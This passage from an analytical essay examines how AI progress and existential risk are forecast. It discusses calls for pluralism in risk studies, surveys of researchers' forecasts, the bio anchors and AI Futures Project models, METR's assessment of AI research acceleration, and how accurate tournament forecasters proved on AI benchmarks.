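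They wanted more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and political science, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe. They also wanted the whole community to share the power to support new approaches, instead of leaving it to a few funders. They called for the field to respect and include people outside the groups usually considered experts.

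In the discussion that followed, Futerman, the statement's main author, doubted that anyone could be an expert on existential risk, because no existential catastrophe had ever happened. In Goldman's terms, nobody has shown strong expertise in predicting human extinction, but an epidemiologist still knows more than most people about how a pandemic would spread. So including non-experts is no reason to weight everyone's estimates equally.

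The signatories conceded that pluralism would take time, money and energy that the field could use elsewhere. The most influential people would have to give up some power. Conflict would increase, and the field would be slower to agree on priorities.

### Objections and replies

Readers criticised the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. One complained that the signatories had praised pluralism without naming the missing views. This reader wanted a list of neglected views that deserved another look and a list of those that should stay neglected.

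Futerman answered that the text had to be vague to win broad agreement, and that the signatories wanted to start a debate. When the reader asked for details, Futerman suggested studying what makes societies vulnerable, mapping how one crisis sets off another, and investigating the organisations that create the most risk. Futerman also thought that the field would have considered pausing AI development much earlier if it had actively discussed geoengineering and AI together. These examples are more useful than the statement because a funder could pay for one of the projects and later check whether it had changed anyone's estimate.

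Another critic argued that "Differences are a strength", taken literally, implies that the field needs more homophobes and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. The critic suspected that the signatories really wanted demographic diversity and more left-wing environmentalism. Futerman denied this and pointed to the range of people who had signed, but agreed that the field should exclude racists, for instance, and that it would be hard to decide where to draw the line. Futerman trusted a more pluralistic community to work this out over time.

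The critic replied that everyone already agrees some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, so a call for more diversity has little content without a way to tell them apart. Forecasters, at least, can do this by asking how far a new source's errors would differ from those of existing sources. This test would favour a well-informed sceptic over a tenth researcher from the same institute, whatever their backgrounds. It would not settle whom a community should welcome on moral grounds.

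The same critic argued that effective altruism is a tiny part of the wider world of people trying to do good, and that its distinctive way of thinking challenges the rest. Making it more like other movements could increase the variety of views within it but reduce the variety overall. This is a good objection to any reform that would make every group diverse in the same way, because a reader who consults several groups loses little if each is narrow in a different way. Futerman replied that the statement was about existential risk studies as a whole, and that effective altruism could be one part of a more varied field.

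A commenter who described internal discussions at the Cambridge centre said that some dissenting groups were much more activist than others, and that quieter dissenters struggled to be heard. Outsiders had come to associate the centre with views that many of its members rejected. Futerman agreed that this was a danger, admitted to being loud, and hoped that spreading funding decisions more widely would help. A forecaster can address the problem more directly by collecting estimates through anonymous questionnaires, as in a Delphi exercise, and limiting each person to one answer.

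Funders also have limited resources, and one commenter pointed out that the more criteria they use to choose people, the less well they can satisfy each one. Futerman replied that the existing criteria already failed to reward novel ideas, and suggested a lottery among all proposals that met a minimum standard. A lottery makes sense if funders cannot tell which acceptable proposals are best, but it wastes information if they can.

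Futerman added that greater diversity could be cheap. One programme had built what Futerman described as the world's largest geoengineering research team, entirely in developing countries, for what Futerman believed was less than the cost of a fellowship scheme in Cambridge. The example does not show whether greater diversity improves a field's forecasts.

### Which reasons concern accuracy?

Hedging and learning from disagreement are epistemic reasons for pluralism, meaning they concern finding out what is true. The need for coalitions is a political reason, and moral uncertainty is an ethical one. Only the epistemic reasons bear directly on whether forecasts are accurate.

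A field that hedges by developing five models is less likely to miss the right one than a field that develops only one, but its forecasts improve only if someone combines the models sensibly or finds out which ones work. Similarly, disagreement helps most directly when it leads to something that both sides can check.

Coalitions help people act on a forecast, but they can make it less accurate if members soften their estimates to stay together. Two people with different moral views can both put the chance of extinction at 10% and disagree completely about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. Including both in the decision may make it fairer, but it does not make the 10% estimate more accurate. Cremer and Kemp accept that whether most people share a philosophical view has no bearing on whether it is right.

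People's values can affect the accuracy of their forecasts, because they affect which evidence people look for. People who live with a technology may also know things about it that researchers do not. Nurses who use an AI system every day, for example, may have noticed failures that its developers missed. A forecaster can check whether the new participants supply new information. Even if they do not, there may be good ethical reasons to include them, particularly in a field that advises governments.

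### What using many methods would involve

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 66 sources to examine how researchers estimate the probability of existential hazards. They found that 45% of the sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They also rated ten methods on rigour (how well a method uses limited evidence), handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication.

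| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees, which trace the ways a system could fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks, which also model how causes depend on one another | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
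| Adapting large existing models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys that average opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Averages that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, including Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

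Beard and colleagues rated no method best on everything. They called these ratings informal and were less certain of some than of others. For AI, they recommended replacing unstructured surveys with structured methods such as Delphi.

Using several methods from this table would not guarantee diverse evidence. One of the sources on AI used a fault tree, but it too relied partly on opinion. Forecasters can also disagree when they use the same method. Two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would cause a pandemic used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million.

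Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel proposed giving the results of every method to a panel of experts, who would make an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues rejected this because it could blend very different perspectives into one, lose insights and introduce bias. They preferred to let researchers choose the method that best suited their purpose. A field can then use many methods even if each researcher specialises in one. However, a government that needs a single probability still has to combine the results, and each official will do this privately unless someone does it openly.

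Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied to the review in 2020 in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He pointed out that methods rated well on rigour, uncertainty and utility tended to be rated badly on accessibility. Using several methods therefore has a drawback, because a small team may learn more from one careful model than from four quick estimates, especially if the estimates all draw on the same opinions.

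Baum also argued that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without considering how severe an event would be. For a single type of event, the probability is

P(event) × P(severity exceeds the threshold | event).

If nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening, and such a war would have a 5% chance of destroying civilisation, the risk of civilisation collapsing through nuclear war is 0.5%. Most of the studies in the review did not estimate the second factor. Two methods might therefore seem to disagree about existential risk when one estimated the chance of war and the other the chance of collapse.

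Baum added that people do not always need a number, because an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers may also learn more from the analysis behind a number than from the number itself. *Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility, but argued that the field could easily improve on both. For example, researchers who offered their own opinions had often failed to explain their reasoning or how uncertain they were, which would have taken little extra effort.

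### Can a forecasting group control what its members do next?

Hiring people with different views can also create conflict about how they use what they learn. Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress. In April 2025, its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that the company aimed to automate the whole economy and that the director of the campaign group PauseAI US had called Besiroglu a traitor.

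*casebash's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the founders had damaged something valuable to everyone. Forecasting groups need people with varied views to counter bias, and they need colleagues to share information freely. According to casebash, this works only if members who worry less about AI do not use what they learn to profit from speeding it up. If they do, other researchers might become less open, and funders worried about AI risk might stop supporting such groups.

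Another commenter thought these demands were incompatible. If Epoch hires people who doubt that AI is dangerous, some of them will see nothing wrong with founding an AI company, but if it hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon, its forecasts will repeat the views it selected for. Barnett defended Mechanize by arguing that faster AI would bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictable long-term harms large enough to outweigh them. Someone with that view would not see founding the company as a betrayal.

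Someone else replied that a forecaster may expect AGI to take decades and still think it would be dangerous, or may consider even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction too high. casebash proposed hiring people with varied beliefs but holding them all to the same rules of conduct, much as journalists with different politics all agree not to take bribes from the people they cover. The commenter who had seen a contradiction objected that a contract against founding AI companies would probably be illegal, that a weak social norm would not work, and that a strong one would drive away people who disagreed with it.

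The last point is the most important for accuracy, because a rule about conduct can change the mix of forecasts. Suppose 100 people apply to a forecasting group, and half expect AGI before 2035 while half expect it later. If a rule against speeding up AI deters 10% of the first half and 50% of the second, 45 people who expect AGI before 2035 and 25 who expect it later remain. The share who expect a later date has fallen from 50% to 36%, although nobody asked applicants for their forecasts. The group could reduce this bias by also collecting forecasts from outsiders without access to its confidential work.

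Financial opportunities can bias forecasts too. One commenter worried that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. A forecaster who plans to leave their job to found an AI company already has a financial interest in the forecast.

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the organisation was neutral on whether advancing AI would benefit society. Sevilla welcomed staff with different beliefs as long as their work served Epoch's mission, and expected some to leave when it no longer did. Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize, while another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

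A forecasting group can enforce some rules without choosing people for their opinions. It can protect confidential information, require staff to disclose their business plans, and keep them off projects in which they have a financial interest. It can also disclose its own funding. Epoch told contributors to its mathematics benchmark about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla admitted that this was wrong and promised to disclose such funding to all contributors in future.

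Rules like these cannot stop former employees from using their general knowledge of AI, which was much of what the critics objected to. casebash later suggested that funders support a second organisation whose staff they could trust with sensitive findings. Someone replying from Epoch's side welcomed more competitors and listed several groups whose work already overlapped with Epoch's, including METR and the AI Futures Project. If those groups hire by different rules, readers can compare their forecasts to see whether the rules affected the results.

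## Where do AI forecasts rest on expert opinion, and how do their authors defend it?

Readers comparing forecasts from different groups need to know which parts each group measured and which parts its members judged. A survey of researchers consists entirely of judgement. A model may rely on judgement for only two or three of its inputs, but those inputs can determine the date it forecasts.

### Asking researchers for dates

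For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. They questioned whether AI experts would predict any better than the political experts Tetlock had studied, who did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They added that AI depends on scientific breakthroughs, which look even harder to predict.

They answered that single breakthroughs may be unpredictable but long-run progress often isn't. Computer hardware, genomics and solar energy have improved at impressively regular rates, and so has AI's performance at games and computer vision. Experts who know these trends can use them in their forecasts. Averaging many predictions also tends to be more accurate than picking one at random. And because the researchers expected AI to reach many of the survey's milestones within ten years, it would soon be possible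 to check which of them were reliable.

Anyone can extend a regular trend, so the regularity of trends is a weaker reason to rely on researchers than it seems. Researchers add something only if they can tell when a trend is about to change, and the survey did not test that. Averaging their forecasts does not remove any errors they share.

In the later paper, with 2,778 respondents, Grace and colleagues claimed less for expert opinion. They wanted surveys combined with other sources because there is no established method for making these judgements well. AI researchers know the technology well enough to make educated guesses, but they aren't experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical influences on progress. This is a good defence of including a survey among one's sources, but it doesn't settle how much weight the survey should get.

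### Almost the same question, decades apart

Both surveys contain a warning about giving expert opinion that weight. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In the 2023 survey, both groups were told to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

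An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers put it decades later:

| Year of survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Different groups answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But two groups of hundreds of people from the same population should not differ by 69 years in their forecasts of nearly the same event.

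Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about four particular jobs, and thinking about concrete examples may have made respondents more cautious. Despite the instructions, some may also have considered physical work or the time employers would take to adopt the machines.

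One of the four jobs was AI researcher, and the 2016 answers about it are hard to reconcile with the same respondents' forecasts for tasks in general. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within 30 years, but to be able to take over the job of AI researcher only after 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Researchers may well know about difficulties in their own work that outsiders miss, but those difficulties should have delayed both dates, because "every task" includes the tasks of AI research.

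The answers also depend on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents estimated the year by which machines would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the others estimated the chance of this happening by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so the survey gave them equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore depends on that weighting as well as on the researchers' opinions.

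These problems affect the dates more than the changes between surveys, because each survey used nearly the same questions. The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by thirteen between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Readers can be fairly confident that researchers' expectations moved sharply earlier in 2023, but can have little confidence in the forecast date of 2047 itself.

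The AI Futures Project cites the framing effects and the lack of consensus as reasons to make its own forecast. According to its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), most experts do not seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. That is a fair reason to look beyond surveys, but anyone who builds a model still has to choose its inputs.

### Anchoring a forecast to the brain

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI comparable to the human brain using 2020 algorithms. Cotra also estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. In the model, AGI arrives when developers can afford enough effective compute, and Cotra's median date for this was 2050.

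Forecasters used the brain as a target when they had no direct evidence of what AGI would require, but the comparison alone did not determine a date. Hans Moravec, a pioneer of the approach, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons in about 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which the AI Futures Project considers a surprisingly good result for the method.

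Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data. The estimates for spending and the price of computing were close, but the estimate for algorithms was far too low. Cotra estimated that their efficiency would improve by 30% a year, and it improved by about 200% a year. Over ten years, 30% a year makes algorithms about 14 times as efficient, and 200% a year about 59,000 times.

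Cotra had warned that this input rested on "very little research". Readers could tell from the warning where to look for a large error, which a single published median of 2050 would not have shown them. Estimating what companies would be willing to spend also took judgement, so the inputs' success or failure did not depend simply on whether they were measured or judged.

### Which inputs did the AI Futures Project measure?

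The AI Futures Project's model uses evidence from AI systems instead of the brain. It estimates when AI will automate coding, then how long AI will take to become a Superhuman AI Researcher by also matching the best human researchers' "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Data support some of the inputs, and the project calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

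The version of December 2025 dated the automation of coding by extending METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI can complete. That length had been doubling at intervals of months, but the project expects the doublings to speed up, because AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have no finite limit. How much they speed up makes a large difference. Suppose the next doubling takes five months. If every later one does too, 20 doublings take 100 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, 20 doublings take

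5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) ≈ 44 months,

and infinitely many would take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Forecasters strongly disagree about which kind of curve to expect.

This was one reason why Lifland and colleagues preferred a different method in August 2026, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's estimates combined experiments, surveys, other people's opinions and guesswork:

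| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How fast programmers work with AI, compared with normal | 2 times | An experiment by METR (1.04 to 1.2 times, probably too low), a survey of Anthropic's staff (4 times), and one researcher's private estimate for all AI research labour (1.7 times) |
| Time for the excess over normal speed to double | 5 months | Staff surveys, which implied about 3.5 months after a correction, and the opinions of two researchers who thought it was longer |
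| Speed at which AI has fully automated coding | 20 times | The full model's 32 times, reduced because AI may use its labour less efficiently than people |

Kokotajlo's own reading of the evidence gave a time shorter than five months, but he lengthened his entry to five months in partial deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respected.

The excess over normal speed has to grow from 1 to 19, so the calculation is

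5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

which leads from August 2026 to May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows which judgements matter. Using the staff survey's 4 times for the present speed-up brings the date forward to September 2027, and using the top of METR's experimental range, 1.2 times, pushes it back to May 2029. A doubling time of 3.5 months gives November 2027. Raising the final threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by only about four months, to September 2028.

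The threshold is the input furthest from anything observed, but it affects the forecast least. The present speed-up matters much more, and researchers could measure it among programmers already at work. Better experiments on the speed-up would therefore improve the forecast more than further debate about the threshold.

The full model includes more inputs, and each author chose their own values and their own weights for the different methods. Their overall median dates for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Three people who shared a model and its data differed by more than two years, and publishing their forecasts separately lets readers see this disagreement. Grace and colleagues instead averaged their respondents' probability curves into one, which is more practical with thousands of people but makes it easier to mistake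 the average for a consensus.

The authors also adjust the model's results by hand. In December 2025, the model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding with Lifland's inputs, but his overall forecast was mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and left out a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo felt automated coding could not be more than five years away, but thought this intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

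### The November update depends on METR's judgement

When Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher into 2027, their biggest single source was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that for this assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, its computing power and its staffing. The team also read employee surveys and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

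The resulting estimate is that progress had doubled in pace, but the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but only tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

If causes of acceleration multiply together, one can reproduce Lifland and colleagues' factor of 1.7 from an overall acceleration of 2 and an 80% share for AI, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. With a 50% share, the result would be 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41. With an 80% share but METR's lower figure of 1.4 for overall acceleration, it would be 1.4^0.8 ≈ 1.31. Much of the apparent precision of Lifland and colleagues' February 2027 date therefore comes from METR's judgement about AI's share.

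Their simpler extrapolations depend less on this guess but have other weaknesses. Extending the employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, though the authors admit that those reports may be too optimistic. Extending the recent growth in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty about the inputs is handled. The full model also gives dates later than February 2027 when a second condition is added, that AI had sped up progress by 1.2 times in May 2026.

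Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and used this right on most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even Cotra, who now works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version when writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). That essay argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra and the AI Futures Project reason separately about what follows from METR's estimate, but neither provides independent evidence for the estimate itself.

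Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asks why anyone needed METR's account when AI companies had already described their internal pace. In Mowshowitz's view, people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier failure to listen to the companies. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

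There was still a good reason to wait for METR. Anthropic disclosed in an S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it might soon cross its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors may pay more for a company whose research is accelerating. An outside evaluator that has seen the internal data can add evidence that the company's own statement cannot, even if the company controls what the evaluator publishes.

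Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR studied the automation of AI research, but Lifland and colleagues also forecast AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. People who expect that step to take much longer usually argue that AI developers will struggle to collect data in fields outside AI research. METR's findings are not relevant to that argument, so they give these people no reason to change their minds about it.

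Tadepalli also thinks that growth in the computing power used for experiments, rather than training, probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, AI's share may be lower than 80%. Tadepalli made this criticism after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings.

### Do equations disguise opinion?

Critics of the model that accompanied *AI 2027* argued that its equations made personal beliefs look like findings. One commenter thought it plausible that parts of the supporting documents conveyed too much objectivity, but thought that *AI 2027* as a whole described its process fairly well. The commenter also thought it was clear that the exact dates did not come from a simple extrapolation. A counterargument was that METR's trend in coding tasks provided such an extrapolation, based on real data.

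The AI Futures Project replies that its members would have to weigh the same considerations anyway, and that a model lets them do so openly instead of in their heads. Readers can see the guesses and change them on the project's website. The project also thinks quantitative extrapolations have generally been more accurate than intuition alone.

The model's history supports part of this reply, because working on the equations changed the authors' opinions instead of only restating them. In 2025, improvements to how the model handled automated research made its median date for automated coding three to five years later. That July, one author's median for AGI also moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Critics could find errors because the authors had written down their assumptions.

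The same history also supports the critics, because the project reports that improvements to its modelling changed its views more than new empirical evidence did. A reader who saw only the new median could easily have assumed that events in the world had caused the change. Modellers can prevent this by reporting how far the date moves when each guess changes, and by separating the effect of new data from that of new equations.

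### Asking experts which methods to use

Expert opinion can also shape the choice of methods before anyone makes a forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to the Delphi study that recommended a wide variety of methods. Most had experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting. Fifteen took part, and twelve of them later scored the proposed methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

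| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics with judgement | 4.52 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 |
| Immersive observation of AI laboratories | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| Adjustment of forecasts by experts | 3.80 | 4.60 |
| Delphi | 3.69 | 4.29 |
| Eliciting expert opinion in general | 3.38 | 3.75 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

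The study used expert judgement to assess methods that include expert judgement, but this circularity does little to explain the scores, because the panel did not rate its own method best. The average importance score for all methods was 3.64, and the experts rated Delphi close to that and general elicitation below it. They rated extrapolation higher, and combining judgement with statistics highest.

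The procedure may have influenced the recommendation to use many methods. Each expert could propose any number of methods in the first round, and the organisers merged the proposals into a list of 29. Fifteen people with different backgrounds will produce a long list even if each relies on only two or three methods. The organisers also asked readers not to ignore a method because of a low score. The result shows that the experts together saw promise in many methods, but not that any of them thought one forecaster should use them all, let alone that doing so improves accuracy.

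Many participants also left items blank, so only six people scored the importance of combining statistics with judgement. The organisers found signs that the people who chose to take part were not representative, with too many practitioners relative to researchers. They rightly considered this acceptable for a study meant to suggest research topics. The panel's views are a reasonable starting point for choosing a forecasting method until there are results to compare. The research question the panel scored as most important, at 4.62, was how best to validate forecasts of AI progress.

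Forecasters have since used some of the methods on the list. Lifland's change from 2030 to 2032 is an example of adjustment by an expert. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to immersive observation, which the panel considered important but among the hardest methods to carry out.

### When is it reasonable to fall back on judgement?

Forecasters often turn to experts because they have no data. This is a good reason when the expert has seen something relevant that others cannot, as METR's team had at Anthropic. It is a weaker one when the forecaster could get data with more work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite measurements of algorithms' efficiency from 2020, the year of Cotra's report, so further research could have replaced at least some of the judgement in the report's weakest input. Where nobody has data or relevant experience, as with the speed at which AI has fully automated coding,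 an expert's number is only a placeholder, though it does little harm if the forecast barely depends on it.

Sometimes forecasters have data but no agreed model, so someone has to decide whether doublings will speed up, or how much weight to give revenue compared with programmers' speed. Experts can reasonably decide this if they also report the result under each alternative. In August, Lifland and colleagues found that their three methods gave similar dates for automated coding, which they considered somewhat encouraging. When the methods agree like this, the choice of weights hardly matters. But the agreement would be stronger evidence if separate teams had chosen the inputs, because authors who already expect a certain date may unintentionally choose values that lead to it.

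A **changed trend** is a more dangerous reason, because it allows a forecaster to dismiss any data that conflict with their opinion. It helps if someone has stated in advance what would count as a change. Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 set its threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra compared METR's findings with that threshold and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Judging the cause still took expertise, but the threshold made it clear to both sceptics and enthusiasts what they were arguing about.

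Lack of time also limited the November update. Lifland and colleagues published it five days after METR's report, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and asked for corrections. They could not reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model had failed. They said they hurried because the subject was urgent, but its urgency depends partly on the forecast itself, since they could have spent another month checking if a Superhuman AI Researcher is many years away.

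Publishing early was still defensible, since a warning about 2027 would be of little use in 2028. Urgency justifies using a quick judgement until a better analysis is ready, but it does not make the judgement more accurate. The November dates are therefore best treated as provisional until the authors work out what their August model got wrong.

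## Whose forecasts of AI progress have been most accurate?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will replace the best human researchers. But forecasters have also made many shorter-term predictions about AI, such as how it would perform on a particular test or how much AI companies would earn. Enough of these outcomes are now known to compare the forecasters' accuracy.

### The 2022 tournament

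In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 domain experts and 89 superforecasters answered the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online with fellow experts or fellow superforecasters, and finally joined mixed groups and forecast again. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030.

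By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

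The experts were clearly more accurate about AI, however. Three questions were about the best scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts expected this in 2030, but AI reached gold level in July 2025.

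| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four, but still badly wrong. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' answers have an average Brier score of 0.58, and the superforecasters' have 0.82. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

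On climate technology, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so some of their lead on AI may come from a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, although two climate questions are too few to show this.

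Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group did. Taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, over five times the largest gap between groups. But the median did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and individual forecasters did not beat one that predicted no change. Both algorithms had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

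The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge who was right about long-run dangers. But when they compared participants' accuracy with the same participants' estimates of various risks by 2100, they found correlations close to zero. The superforecasters' errors in forecasting benchmark results, which Larsen counted against them, are therefore weak evidence against their estimates of extinction risk.

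### Are the odds 17 to 1 or 3 to 1?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far the benchmark results should move a reader's trust towards the experts. Each ratio in the table is the strength of one result as evidence that the experts' probabilities were the better guide. If the three benchmark results were independent, a reader could multiply their ratios:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) ≈ 2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 ≈ 17.

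Someone who had trusted both groups equally would now be about 94% confident in the experts. Including the Olympiad would raise that to about 98.5%.

These results were not independent, though. All three benchmarks test language models, and advances that raised scores on one tended to raise scores on the others. A superforecaster who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have been wrong on all three questions because of that one mistake, and multiplying the ratios counts it three times.

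The correct calculation uses each group's probability for a result given the earlier ones:

P(MATH) × P(MMLU | MATH) × P(QuALITY | MATH and MMLU).

The published results do not include these conditional probabilities, but we can calculate the limiting case. If the three results are as strongly correlated as the forecasts allow, the chance of all three equals the smallest of their individual probabilities, which is 21.4% for the experts and 7.2% for the superforecasters, a ratio of 3.0.

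A less extreme case gives nearly the same answer. After learning the MATH result, the experts might have raised their probability for MMLU to 70% and the superforecasters to 60%. After learning both results, they might have given QuALITY 80% and 75% respectively. The odds would then be 2.30 × 1.17 × 1.07, or about 2.9 to 1. The first surprise provides most of the evidence, because both groups would have expected the other two results once they knew about it.

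The true figure could be higher if superforecasters were slow to learn from surprises, and an earlier experiment suggests that some were. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts of AI benchmarks that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from Hypermind, a forecasting company, underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. The best-calibrated forecasts came from the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who knows machine learning well. But the experiment also covered MATH and part of the same boom in language models, so it is only partly new evidence.

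In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Weighting the groups equally gives 5%, odds of 3 to 1 for the experts give 7%, and odds of 17 to 1 give 8.6%. No weighting can give more than 9%, so reweighting cannot correct an error that both groups made. Both underestimated AI on all four resolved questions, so that shared error is a bigger concern than the exact odds.

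### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters.

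The panel fixes several weaknesses of earlier surveys. Its organisers tell panellists how they will settle each question, and they pay more for accurate forecasts. The same people will answer some questions again in later years, so researchers can see who changes their mind. Panellists also take their time, with the median expert spending 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spending 90.

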